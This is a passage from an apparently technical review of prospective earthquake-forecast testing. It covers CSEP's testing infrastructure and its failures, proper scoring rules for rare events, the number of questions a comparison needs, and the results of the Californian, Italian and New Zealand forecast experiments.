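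Revisions cause a different problem for next-day models, because the catalogue is also their input. A model that runs at midnight can use only what the catalogue contains that night. Just after a large earthquake, many small aftershocks are missing because the recordings overlap. Rerunning the model years later with a corrected catalogue may produce a better forecast than was possible at the time. A fair rerun must use the catalogue as it stood that night, so it was important for the centre to store its inputs.

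### Four hundred models on four continents

*Prospective Testing of Earthquake Forecast Models in Europe* (Wiemer, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2008) presented plans for a centre in Zurich, which later tested forecasts for Italy. Centres also opened in Wellington and Tokyo. In a talk on CSEP's role in seismic hazard, Schorlemmer, Jackson and Jordan said there were more than 100 models by 2010. *Recent Achievements of the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Liukis, Werner and colleagues, 2015) counted 435 models, with forecasts for periods from 30 minutes to five years.

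These totals overstate the variety of ideas because each version of a model counts separately. The Californian database of next-day forecasts, for example, covers 25 models from nine research groups, and ten of the models are versions of ETAS. Several others are weighted averages of models already in the test. Having many versions of ETAS helps researchers find out which of its details matter, but it leaves few real alternatives to compare ETAS with.

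China's centre took much longer to complete. Liukis and colleagues listed it as operating in 2015, but the 2018 overview described it as still under development. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Operation and Prospect of China CSEP Test Center* that it was completed at the end of 2023 and accepted by CSEP in 2024. It runs ten kinds of forecasting model, and the results feed into an official annual report on earthquake prospects in China. For network security reasons, people outside China cannot use the system, so the centre only partly meets CSEP's principles, which include transparency.

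After the Keck grant, CSEP relied mainly on SCEC, which the National Science Foundation and the US Geological Survey fund. The Global Earthquake Model Foundation paid for work in Potsdam on testing forecasts of ground shaking. The participants in each experiment agreed on the region, data and scoring.

### What broke

By 2017 the Los Angeles centre was struggling to keep up. According to *CSEP 2.0* (Maechling, Silva and colleagues, 2017), a single server ran all the forecasts and tests for California, the Pacific and the globe, and had to finish each day's work within 24 hours. The archives of four of the 19 forecast groups had been incomplete since a software release in November 2016. The server could rerun missing forecasts only when it was otherwise idle, so catching up would take months.

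Bayona, Serafini and colleagues report in the supplementary material to their evaluation that some forecasts were "irretrievably lost" through processing failures, especially after 2016. A centre that has kept the code and the inputs can in principle regenerate any forecast, but in practice this depended on the upkeep of one ageing installation.

Few forecasts are missing from the Californian record. Zhuang's ETAS has a forecast for every day in eleven years, and the worst-affected model lacks 23 days out of nearly six years. Serafini and colleagues attribute most of the gaps to technical problems, such as failures to reach the catalogue or run a model's code. Gaps do little harm on quiet days, but they would be more worrying if they tended to follow large earthquakes, because the days after large earthquakes decide the scores.

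Serafini and colleagues also found five dates for which a model had two different forecasts on file. They compared each pair with the model's forecasts for the days before and after, and kept the one that fitted better. If neither fitted clearly better, they kept the more recent one. Five choices among more than 50,000 forecasts can hardly have changed the results, but they were made after the earthquakes had happened, which the system was meant to prevent. A rule for duplicates, written in 2007, would have avoided the problem.

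The loss of STEP was more serious, and it shows why a test meant to last a decade needs software that will remain available throughout. STEP had been among the strongest models in the early years, but the centre retired it in early 2013 because of problems with a software licence. The original ran on Matlab, a commercial program. A Java version had been running beside it since 2010 but covered a smaller region, so its record is not a direct continuation of the original's.

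For years, outsiders also had trouble getting the forecasts. The RELM tables were on a public website, but Schoenberg and Schorlemmer complained that CSEP's forecasts seemed difficult to obtain "for some reason". Schorlemmer had himself helped to design the testing centre. Serafini and colleagues published the Californian next-day forecasts in August 2025, seven years after the last forecast. Until then, few people outside CSEP could easily check its scores or try other scoring methods on the same forecasts.

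### From one server to a package anyone can run

CSEP began to redesign its system in 2018. According to Graham and colleagues, the old software was hard to extend and the computers were expensive to run. The first major product of the redesign was pyCSEP, a free Python toolkit that reads forecasts, downloads official catalogues and runs the tests. It also accepts forecasts made up of thousands of simulated earthquake catalogues, which can represent clustering directly without assuming that every bin is independent. Newer versions can also score alarms.

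CSEP originally used cells of 0.1 degrees, chosen to match the accuracy of earthquake locations in regions such as California. When it used the same cells for the whole world, it needed 6.48 million, far more than the number of earthquakes available to fill them. The pyCSEP toolkit now also supports grids with small cells where earthquakes are common and large cells where they are rare.

Besides scoring forecasts, a testing centre has to run the models, manage their data and keep the results. *floatCSEP* (Iturrieta, Savran and colleagues, 2026) presents software that does all of this on an ordinary workstation. The organiser writes a short text file that names the region, dates, magnitudes, catalogue, models and tests. The program builds each model inside a container, a sealed software environment that behaves the same way on different computers. It then generates the forecasts, scores them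 and writes a report. One command brings an experiment up to date with the latest earthquakes, and another repeats a finished experiment and compares the new results with the old.

If floatCSEP had existed in 2007, the failure of one server would have mattered much less, because anyone with a copy of the package could have continued the testing. The package also makes the scores easier to check, because a critic can rerun the experiment, change one test and see whether the ranking changes.

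The old centre received the code, recorded the date and kept the modellers out. The new design drops these controls. Someone who runs floatCSEP at home can try twenty versions of a model and publish only the best, and the package will reproduce that one. To prevent this, someone else has to hold a dated copy of every version before the forecast period begins. CSEP can do this for its official experiments. In February 2026, more than seven years after the daily Californian forecasts stopped, Iturrieta and colleagues said that CSEP planned to use floatCSEP for new experiments.

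The program also lets researchers add new models to finished experiments. Serafini and colleagues advise anyone adding a model to the Californian forecasts to fit it only to earthquakes from before 2008, and to give it only the data available before each forecast day. Even then the test is only pseudo-prospective, because the researcher may already know about the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake.

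## Scoring rules for rare events, and how many outcomes they need

A test can rank the wrong forecast first if its score rewards something other than accuracy, even when the forecasts are frozen and the catalogue is agreed on. The danger is greatest with rare events, because a forecast of "never" is right almost every time.

### Scores that reward honest forecasts

Let *q* be the true probability of a yes-or-no event and *p* the forecast. A scoring rule gives *S*(*p*, 1) points if the event happens and *S*(*p*, 0) if it doesn't, so the expected score is

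*q* *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) *S*(*p*, 0).

The rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than *p* = *q*, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower one. Forecasters don't know *q*, but the same algebra applies to their beliefs, so under a strictly proper rule, someone who believes the probability is 30% expects the best score from reporting 30%.

Some natural rules fail this requirement. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast *p* and the outcome, which is 1 − *p* if the event happens and *p* if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the event has probability *q*, the expected penalty is *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*). For any *q* below one half, this is smallest at *p* = 0, so a forecaster who believes the event has a 30% chance minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 0.

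Squaring the distance solves the problem. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is −(*p* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is

−*q*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *q*)*p*² = −*q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster can change only the last term, which is zero when *p* = *q* and negative otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected value, *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), has slope (*q* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)). The slope is positive when *p* is below *q* and negative when *p* is above it, so the expected score also peaks only at *p* = *q*. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), researchers developed such rules into a general method in the 1970s, with applications in meteorology, economics and psychology.

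### One chance in a thousand

An honest forecast does best on average under both scores, but the two scores differ in which errors they penalize more. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compares them at *q* = 0.001. This is roughly the probability that a model gave to an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near L'Aquila, in central Italy, in the days before one struck there in 2009. The table shows how much each forecast loses on average compared with an honest one, in millionths of a point.

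| Forecast | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | unlimited |
| 0.0001 | 0.8 | 1,400 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 1 | 310 |
| 0.01 | 81 | 6,700 |

Suppose an event's true probability is 0.001. The Brier score depends on the absolute error, so a forecast of 0 scores better on average than any forecast above 0.002. The log score depends mainly on the ratio between the forecast and the true probability, and its penalty for a forecast of 0 is infinite if the event happens. But it penalizes other low forecasts surprisingly little. A forecast has to be more than 2,000 times too low before its average penalty matches that of one ten times too high.

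The better score depends on the decisions people will base on the forecasts. Suppose officials close a bridge whenever the probability of an earthquake exceeds *c*, the cost of closing it divided by the loss closing it would prevent. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that a proper score adds up the avoidable losses over all values of *c*, with some weight on each. The Brier score weights them equally, while the log score uses the weight 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which is about 250 times larger at *c* = 0.001 than at *c* = 0.5.

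Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, argue that only very small thresholds matter for short-term forecasts of damaging earthquakes, so they prefer a score that emphasises small thresholds, as the log score does. When they compared five models for Italy, a version of ETAS came first on squared error, while a weighted average of three models came first on the score they recommend, though its lead over that ETAS model was not significant.

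The Brier score can also hide skill at forecasting rare events when a test mixes them with common ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that have a 50% base rate and 50 that have a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but only matches the base rate on the other questions, for an average squared error of 0.125. Another only matches the base rate on the rare events but reduces the error on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, and does better overall, with an average of about 0.1. The log score rates the two nearly equally. If the second forecaster achieves its reduction with calibrated forecasts of 18% and 82%, its log score improves on the base rate by 0.22 per even-odds question, compared with 0.20 per rare question for the first.

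Unlimited penalties are awkward in practice, so some designers put a floor under the log score. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, includes an optional log score that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, and shows that this makes the score improper. With that floor, anyone who believes a probability is below about 0.27% gets the best expected score by reporting 0, which harms forecasts of the rare events that the log score is supposed to handle well. It would be better to forbid forecasts below some limit, so that nobody can gain by reporting 0.

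A proper score also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability that the scorer will record the event, which may differ from the probability that it happens. If scorers get 1% of outcomes wrong at random, an event with a 0.1% chance of happening has a 1.1% chance of being recorded, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting 1.1%.

### Betting against the other forecasters

CSEP researchers have also ranked models by the parimutuel gambling score, named after the pooled betting at racetracks. Zechar and Zhuang (2014), in *A parimutuel gambling perspective to compare probabilistic seismicity forecasts*, wanted a score that needed no reference model and that a single earthquake could not dominate. They compare a forecast that gives very high probabilities to 99 of 100 earthquakes and a tiny one to the last with a forecast that gives moderate probabilities to all 100. The log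 score may rank the second forecast higher because of that one earthquake, even though the first seems intuitively better.

This objection is weaker than it looks. If the first forecast gave 90% to each of the 99 earthquakes and the second gave 50% to each of the 100, the second would get the better log score only if the first had given the last one a probability below about 3 in 10²⁶, and being that certain of something false is a serious mistake.

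In the gambling score, each of *k* forecasters stakes one unit on every bin, putting *p* on an earthquake and 1 − *p* on none. Those who bet on the actual outcome share the pot of *k* units in proportion to their stakes. If *p̄* is the average forecast, the profit is *p*/*p̄* − 1 when an earthquake happens and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p̄*) − 1 when none does. The expected profit is

(*p* − *p̄*)(*q* − *p̄*) / (*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)).

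Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is improper with three or more forecasters. Suppose that one competitor reports the truth, *q*. A rival who reports *p* has an expected lead over this competitor of

(*p* − *q*)(*q* − *p̄*) / (*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)),

which is positive whenever *p* and the average lie on opposite sides of the truth. With only two forecasters, the average lies between *p* and *q*, so this can't happen and the score is proper. With three, it happens easily. If the truth is 0.001 and the forecasts are 0, 0.001 and 0.003, the average is too high, and the forecaster who said "never" earns four times as much per bin as the honest one.

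Researchers could avoid this by scoring each model separately against a reference model, but ranking the models by those scores creates another bias. Serafini and colleagues studied a case with 10,000 bins, each with a true event probability of 0.001. They compared a correct forecast with one that was three times too low, using a reference model that was five times too high. The gambling score significantly favoured the low forecast 33% of the time and almost never favoured the correct one. The log score favoured the correct forecast 30% of the time and the low one 0.05% of the time, and otherwise showed no significant difference.

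### Likelihood and information gain

A bin can contain several earthquakes. If a forecast expects *x* of them and *y* occur, the Poisson log-likelihood is

*y* ln *x* − *x* − ln *y*!

The last term is the same for every forecast. Adding up the bins rewards a forecast for high rates where earthquakes happened and charges it for the total number it expected. To compare forecasts *A* and *B*, seismologists subtract one total score from the other and divide by the number of earthquakes, *N*. The result is the information gain per earthquake,

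(1/*N*) Σ ln(*aᵢ*/*bᵢ*) − (*A* − *B*)/*N*,

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the two forecasts' rates in the bin where earthquake *i* occurred, and *A* and *B* also stand for the totals they expected. If the totals are equal and *A* had twice *B*'s rate wherever an earthquake struck, the gain is ln 2, or 0.69. But suppose *A* merely doubles every number in *B*, whose total was exactly right. The gain is then 0.69 − 1 = −0.31, so indiscriminate alarm loses.

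MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, suggests essentially the same formula for paying someone to forecast a single rare disaster. The forecaster receives 1 − *p* each time, plus ln *p*, which is negative, if the disaster happens. Someone who believes the probability is one in a million could report one in ten instead, which would cut the penalty for a disaster from 13.8 to 2.3, but they would lose a tenth of the usual payment every time.

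The formula for information gain is derived from the Poisson assumption, but Brehmer and colleagues showed that the comparison is valid without it. If the true expected number is μ, a forecast of *x* has an expected score of μ ln *x* − *x* plus a constant, which is highest at *x* = μ whatever the distribution of the counts. CSEP's usual significance test for information gain is less robust because it misestimates the variance of the score differences. Brehmer and colleagues recommend replacing it with the Diebold–Mariano test from economics, which gives the same ranking but allows for scores that depend on one another.

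### Why passing a test is not a ranking

Schorlemmer and colleagues planned two evaluations for RELM, one testing each forecast's consistency with the data and the other comparing forecasts in pairs. A consistency test checks whether the outcomes are plausible if a given forecast is right. *Evaluating Earthquake Forecast with Likelihood-Based Marginal and Conditional Scores* (Zhuang, 2025) lists CSEP's consistency tests for the number of earthquakes, their magnitudes and their locations.

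Many different forecasts can pass the same test. If 12 earthquakes occur, Poisson forecasts of 8 and of 16 are both consistent with that number at the 5% level. Vague forecasts pass especially easily. The spatial test takes the average log of the forecast rates where earthquakes occurred and compares it with the same average for simulated earthquakes. If a forecast gives every cell the same rate, every pattern of earthquakes has the same average, so the forecast can't fail, however poorly it matches where the earthquakes occurred.

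Good forecasts can also fail consistency tests. Savran, Werner and colleagues explain in *Pseudo-prospective Evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS Forecasts During the 2019 Ridgecrest Sequence* that the number of earthquakes ETAS produces varies more than a Poisson distribution allows, so older tests that assume this distribution reject it too often. Their tests instead compare the real catalogue with thousands simulated by the model. This removes the false rejections caused by the Poisson assumption, but the tests still don't rank models. No model is exactly right, so even the best one will fail with enough data, while a much worse model tested on less data may still pass. Consistency tests are useful mainly for finding what is wrong with a model, such as a total that is too high.

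### Giving large events more weight

Schoenberg and Schorlemmer object that the log-likelihood gives a model the same reward for forecasting a magnitude 3 earthquake as for a magnitude 7. They propose a ratio, *Q*, which divides the average rate that the model forecast at the times and places of the largest 5% of earthquakes by the model's average rate everywhere.

The trouble is that *Q* is linear in the forecast, like the rule that rewarded a forecast of 0 for a 30% event. Take two cells of equal size, where the next large earthquake has a 60% chance of striking the first and a 40% chance of striking the second. A model that puts a share *p* of its total rate in the first cell has an average share of one half, so *Q* is 2*p* if the earthquake strikes there and 2(1 − *p*) if it strikes the other. The expected value is

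0.6 × 2*p* + 0.4 × 2(1 − *p*) = 0.8 + 0.4*p*.

Forecasting the honest share of 0.6 for the first cell scores 1.04, but putting everything in that cell scores 1.20. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer recommend using *Q* for models with similar overall calibration, and checking this with the number test. This check doesn't help here, because both forecasts give the same expected total number of earthquakes.

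*Q* is also very noisy. *Potency-weighted scoring metrics for assessing CSEP Forecasts* (2025) proved that its variance is extremely high relative to its mean. When the paper applied *Q* to CSEP's daily Californian models, the Java version of STEP ranked first in 2012, second in 2014 and last in 2017. In 2014 only three of the 44 earthquakes were in the top 5%.

It also tried a log-likelihood weighted by potency, a measure of an earthquake's size. Whether such a score is proper depends on where the weight is applied. If a weight *w* for large earthquakes multiplies the reward but not the penalty for the expected total, a bin's expected score is *w*μ ln *x* − *x*, which is highest at *x* = *w*μ. With a weight of ten, the best forecast is therefore ten times the true rate. If the organisers instead fix a weight for each magnitude bin in advance and multiply the bin's whole score by it, whether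 or not an earthquake occurs, the best forecast is again μ.

This solution makes large events matter without rewarding exaggeration, but it doesn't increase their number. The magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake released about as much energy as 75,000 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95. If weights had been proportional to energy, it would largely have decided the result of California's eleven-year test of 597 earthquakes.

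### Scoring only the disasters that happened

The public often judges forecasters only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the praise for economists who had predicted the 2007–08 financial crisis, and the trial of Italian scientists for not warning the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison, though the scientists were eventually acquitted.

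If forecasts are scored only on the disasters that happened, a forecaster can score well by always predicting disaster. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes that a forecaster could partly foresee. They compared a perfect forecaster, who used all the available information, with an "extremist", who added a large constant to each perfect forecast. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. The ranking also reversed under the log score, so a proper score doesn't prevent the reversal when evaluators select cases by outcome.

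Among the RELM forecasts that included aftershocks, for example, one by Ebel and colleagues came first when Zechar and Zhuang added up the gambling profits from only the bins where earthquakes had occurred. It had high rates in those bins because it had high rates in general. It lost money over all the bins and significantly overpredicted the number of earthquakes.

Selecting cases by the forecast, as a calibration check does, is harmless. Another option is a weighted score that remains proper, such as the censored likelihood that Lerch and colleagues discuss. When the outcome is in the region of interest, this score is the full log score. Otherwise, it is the log of the total probability that the forecast gave to everything outside the region. A forecaster who exaggerates the chance of disaster therefore scores worse whenever none happens. In the simulation, the censored likelihood ranked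 the perfect forecaster first again.

These scores need a full probability distribution, and Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later provided one.

Weighting a score does not necessarily make a test more powerful. When one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test uses the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data. The log of that ratio is the difference in their ordinary log scores. In most of the simulations by Lerch and colleagues, weighted scores did no better than unweighted ones. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) found a use for them when a forecast is good at extremes but poor elsewhere, because a test based on an ordinary score could reject such a forecast for errors that its users don't care about.

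### How many questions a comparison needs

A proper score favours the better forecast on average, but luck can reverse the order in any finite test. Let *m* be the correct forecast's average lead per question over a rival, and *s* the standard deviation of that lead. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, a test needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² *s*²/*m*²

independent questions. Take a correct forecast of 1% and a rival of 2%, scored by the log score. When the event happens, the correct forecast loses ln 2, or 0.693, to its rival, and when it doesn't, the correct forecast gains ln(0.99/0.98), or 0.0102. Its average lead is 0.0031, with a standard deviation of 0.070, so the test needs about 3,950 questions.

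| Correct forecast | Rival | Independent questions | Events expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 690 | 207 |
| 1% | 2% | 3,950 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 40,000 | 40 |
| 1% | 10% | 220 | 2 |

The last row uses exact binomial probabilities, because the formula is unreliable with so few events.

How well a test can compare forecasts of rare events depends on how many of the events occur. Showing that a forecast is better than one twice as high takes about 40 events, so if the probability is ten times lower, the test needs ten times as many questions. RELM's five-year test had only 31 target earthquakes, too few to separate two forecasts that differ only by a factor of two in their overall rate. Forecasts that also differ in location can be easier to tell apart.

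These numbers are so large because the two forecasts score equally well at a true probability between them. For forecasts of 1% and 2%, that point is 1.44% under the log score, so if the truth is 1%, the comparison has to distinguish 1% from 1.44%. A consistency test can reject a forecast with far fewer questions than a comparison needs to show that its rival is better. When the truth is 1%, it takes only about 1,300 questions to show that 2% is wrong.

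Distinguishing a 1% forecast from a 2% forecast takes thousands of questions with either the Brier score or the log score. The Brier score gives the two forecasts the same expected score if the true probability is 1.5%, so it takes about 3,100 questions to distinguish them if 1% is correct and about 6,150 if 2% is correct. With the log score, it takes about 3,950 and 4,970 respectively.

MacKay calculates that even for common events, a forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 50% has a 16% chance after 100 questions, and a 2% chance after 400, of beating the Brier score of a forecaster who correctly says 50%. MacKay won a departmental tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup with an average lead of 0.002 over the runner-up. By MacKay's rule of thumb, that lead would have to be ten times larger to count as proof of skill.

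All these figures assume independent questions. Suppose instead that the leads on any two questions have correlation ρ. Then *n* questions are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which is always less than 1/ρ. With a correlation of just 0.01, no number of questions is worth more than 100 independent ones, so even the comparison of 30% with 40% is out of reach.

Correlation matters less when it is confined to small groups of questions. Suppose a tournament asks its questions in groups of ten, each covering ten AI benchmarks whose results depend on the same new model. If the leads within each group have a correlation of 0.3 and different groups are independent, the required number of questions rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. Comparing 30% with 40% then takes about 2,550 questions, and comparing 1% with 2% takes about 14,600.

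Seismologists face a similar problem with overlapping forecasts. The Italian models that Brehmer and colleagues studied issued a forecast every day for the next seven days, so one earthquake could affect seven scores. Their data contain 1,834 earthquake counts but only about 260 different earthquakes. The Diebold–Mariano test accounts for this overlap by including the covariances between scores up to six days apart in the variance. It can't correct for dependence that nobody has identified, such as a delay at one AI company that affects half the questions in a tournament.

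## What the prospective earthquake tests found and could not decide

One of the simplest entries won the RELM test. For their forecast, known as HKJ, Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson took the Californian earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more since 1981 and spread each one over the area around it, using a smaller area where earthquakes were closer together. They assumed that larger earthquakes would strike where small ones had been common, at a constant rate. The forecast used no fault data, strain measurements or theory of how ruptures begin.

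### A map of small earthquakes

*Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) evaluates HKJ and five rival RELM forecasts over another ten years. The table shows each rival's information gain per earthquake over HKJ, so a negative number means HKJ did better. The first period had 31 target earthquakes and the second had 40.

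| What the rival forecast used | 2006–2010 | 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Plate motions, ground deformation and faults | −0.70 | −1.62 |
| Places where earthquake rates had fluctuated strongly | −0.31 | −3.38 |
| Past earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above | −1.64 | −2.95 |
| Earthquakes since 1800, southern California only | −1.04 | −0.33 |
| Strain in the crust, southern California only | −0.53 | −0.29 |

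If a forecast has the same expected total number of earthquakes as HKJ, a gain of −3.38 means that its rate was typically about one twenty-ninth of HKJ's in the places where earthquakes struck.

HKJ scored higher than all five rivals in both periods, but the order of the rivals was much less stable. Holliday and colleagues' forecast, which relied on fluctuating rates, came closest to HKJ in the first period but was by far the worst in the second. The two forecasts for southern California came closer to HKJ in the second period, when the differences between their scores and HKJ's were not statistically significant.

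HKJ's success was a problem for official hazard models, which rely heavily on faults. Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer (2017), in *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California*, compared the main-shock versions of the RELM forecasts with two models from the US Geological Survey. One underlies the national hazard maps. The other, UCERF2, is nearly identical, except that on some faults it raises the probability of a rupture as time passes since the last one. The seismic gap maps were based on the same idea.

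HKJ was significantly better than UCERF2 between 2006 and 2010, but not between 2011 and 2015. UCERF2's adjustment for elapsed time did not improve its score in any period, but the adjustment affects such a small part of the region that these tests could hardly have detected a benefit.

The two five-year periods contained only 17 and 12 main shocks, though Bayona and colleagues count 20 in the first. HKJ and ten other RELM forecasts overestimated the number of main shocks in the quiet second period, while both official models passed every consistency test. But the official models underestimated the number over the 40 years from 1967 to 2006, even though their makers had used earthquakes from those years to build them. Strader and colleagues concluded that five years is too short to assess a long-term forecast in California.

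The official models' one notable success was giving the highest rate of any forecast to the site of the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake, the largest of the decade. Someone who cared only about that earthquake would have preferred them to the overall winner.

### Gains that vanished

Since HKJ contains no fault or strain data, combining it with forecasts that do seemed a promising way to beat it. Rhoades and colleagues multiplied HKJ's rate in each cell by a factor that depended on the rate in a partner forecast:

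λ = λ_HKJ · exp(*a* + *b* [ln(1 + λ_partner)]^*c*).

The researchers fitted the constants *a*, *b* and *c* to the RELM earthquakes of 2006 to 2010. On those earthquakes, the hybrids that used plate motions and fluctuating rates each gained about 0.25 per earthquake over HKJ, and the one that used strain gained more than 0.5. Some of these gains were statistically significant. The figures were calculated after subtracting a standard penalty for fitting three constants, which is about 0.1 per earthquake with 31 earthquakes.

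Bayona and colleagues then tested 16 hybrids on the 40 earthquakes of 2011 to 2020. The three gains turned into losses of 0.42, 0.71 and 0.68, and none of the 16 hybrids significantly beat HKJ. The scores fell by 0.67 to about 1.2, many times more than the penalty allowed for.

Several causes are possible. The fit may have captured chance patterns in the few earthquakes available. Models that use faults would have scored better if large earthquakes had occurred on the major faults after 2010, but none did. Some partner forecasts also did much worse than before, but that can't explain why the hybrid that used strain fell behind in the second period, because its partner came closer to HKJ in that period. Multiplication also tends to push a hybrid's rate below HKJ's where the partner's rate is low, so an earthquake in such a cell lowers the hybrid's score a lot.

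The method can work when there are enough data. The Global Earthquake Activity Rate model (GEAR1) also multiplies a map of past earthquakes by a map of strain, but its makers chose the best blend using 1,085 earthquakes. It continued to beat both components on 651 later ones. The Californian hybrids had at most 31 earthquakes, and those for southern California had only 22.

### Italy, New Zealand and a global model

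In Italy, the best models in early results used kinds of data that had not helped in California. *Prospective CSEP Evaluation of 1‐Day, 3‐Month, and 5‐Yr Earthquake Forecasts for Italy* (Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2018) found that the best five-year models took account of faults and historical earthquakes. Models that relied on modern instrumental records, or on local differences in the proportion of large earthquakes, did poorly. *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy* (Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues) similarly found that the best models over ten years used fault data and catalogues covering more than a century. No model adequately described how earthquakes cluster in space, though those with fault data came closer.

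Iturrieta and colleagues also found that the rankings were stable over time, and suggested that ten years may be enough in Italy to separate good models from poor ones. However, when Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2023) scored the Italian models on the years 2014 to 2021 in *Are Regionally Calibrated Seismicity Models More Informative than Global Models?*, two models built from modern instrumental records ranked highest. They attribute the difference from the first five-year test mainly to the Emilia sequence of 2012, which supplied 11 target earthquakes to that test. Only 11 more target earthquakes occurred in the next eight years.

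The two findings are compatible if the stable rankings came from running totals. Once a running total includes the Emilia earthquakes, it includes them in every later year, so the ranking may hardly change even when other models forecast the newer earthquakes better.

The 2023 evaluation mainly compared 19 regional models with GEAR1. GEAR1 did better than one would expect, given that regional modellers have denser networks of instruments, longer histories and detailed maps of faults. In California, HKJ beat GEAR1 by about 1.0 per earthquake over 38 earthquakes, but GEAR1 beat the other three regional models. In New Zealand, with 47 earthquakes, GEAR1 came first, about 0.5 ahead of both the official hazard model and a smoothed map. In Italy, it came third of 13.

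In New Zealand, GEAR1 had the advantage of more recent data than the regional models, which was unrelated to its being global. Its makers used earthquakes up to 2013, including a sequence that year in Cook Strait, while the regional models used data only up to 2006. Several of the target earthquakes later struck the same area. Bayona and colleagues also had to extend GEAR1's forecasts to smaller earthquakes than it was designed for, so they were partly testing their own conversion.

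The New Zealand results repeat a pattern from California. The official model, which uses fault data, did better than GEAR1 at the location of the magnitude 7.8 Kaikōura earthquake of 2016 and some of the surrounding aftershocks. It scored worse overall because GEAR1 did better on earthquakes of around magnitude 5 about 170 km away. Fault data may therefore be more useful for forecasting the largest earthquakes than the average scores suggest, but two earthquakes are far too few to establish this.

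### Counting earthquakes in the next-day test

The next-day forecasts for California provide much more evidence because they cover smaller earthquakes. Bayona and colleagues evaluated the 51,625 forecasts, concentrating on the 21 models that forecast earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 and above. There were 597 such earthquakes. The other six models forecast only earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 and above.

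The count test checks whether a model forecast the right number of earthquakes. Only two of the 21 models passed when the test assumed a Poisson distribution, but 20 passed when it assumed a negative binomial distribution.

The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, μ. A negative binomial distribution allows for clustering by adding a term to the variance:

σ² = μ + μ²/τ,

where a smaller τ means more variation. The hybrid forecasts show how much the choice matters. Rhoades and colleagues scaled those for the whole of California to match 31 earthquakes in five years, or 62 in ten. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 62 puts about 95% of its probability between 47 and 78, so the 40 earthquakes that occurred would count against the forecast. From records going back to 1932, Bayona and colleagues estimated that the variance of the number per decade is about 314. With that variance,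 the range widens to roughly 32 to 101, and the same forecast passes comfortably.

The wider distribution is more realistic, but it makes the test easier to pass. One next-day model overestimated the earthquake rate by about 44% and still passed. The variance also comes from the historical catalogue, not the models, so the test doesn't show whether the models express the right amount of uncertainty. The catalogue since 1932 covers fewer than eight full decades, so it gives only a rough estimate of how much the number of earthquakes varies from one decade to the next.

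The totals are more informative. Nine of the 21 models forecast a total within 20% of the observed number. The Java version of STEP forecast 254 earthquakes over about eight years, and 246 occurred. An early version of ETAS forecast 678 over eleven years, and 579 occurred. These are good results for models whose settings nobody had changed since the test began.

### The days of the large shocks

Every available model forecast too few earthquakes on the days when four major sequences began. These were the magnitude 6.5 Ferndale earthquake of January 2010, El Mayor–Cucapah three months later, a swarm near Brawley in August 2012 and a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Mendocino in March 2014. A swarm is a burst of earthquakes without a single dominant shock. The one near Brawley produced nine target earthquakes on its first day.

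Part of this failure was unavoidable. Bayona and colleagues chose these days because major sequences had begun on them, and even a perfectly calibrated forecast will usually be too low on days chosen that way. But the day before each sequence began, no model gave a large shock a much higher probability than usual.

The models did much better once a sequence was under way. In the two weeks after the Ferndale, Brawley and Mendocino events, more than 80% of the models gave ranges that included the daily count. They were also right in a quiet fortnight in January 2018, which was easy because the correct range was zero to one earthquake a day.

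Forecasts of the El Mayor–Cucapah sequence were less accurate, remaining too low during the first two days, until STEP and an early version of ETAS caught up. Bayona and colleagues concluded that the sequence produced more aftershocks than expected. Most models assume that a shock of a given size produces an average number of aftershocks, which could explain the shortfall, but STEP adjusts to each sequence and its forecasts were also too low at first.

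### Where the earthquakes struck

Fifteen of the 21 models passed the location test. The best adapted their smoothing to the local density of earthquakes. STEP and the early version of ETAS did worst on location, although both had done well on the number of earthquakes. STEP put too much of its probability into a few cells, while the early ETAS spread its probability too widely.

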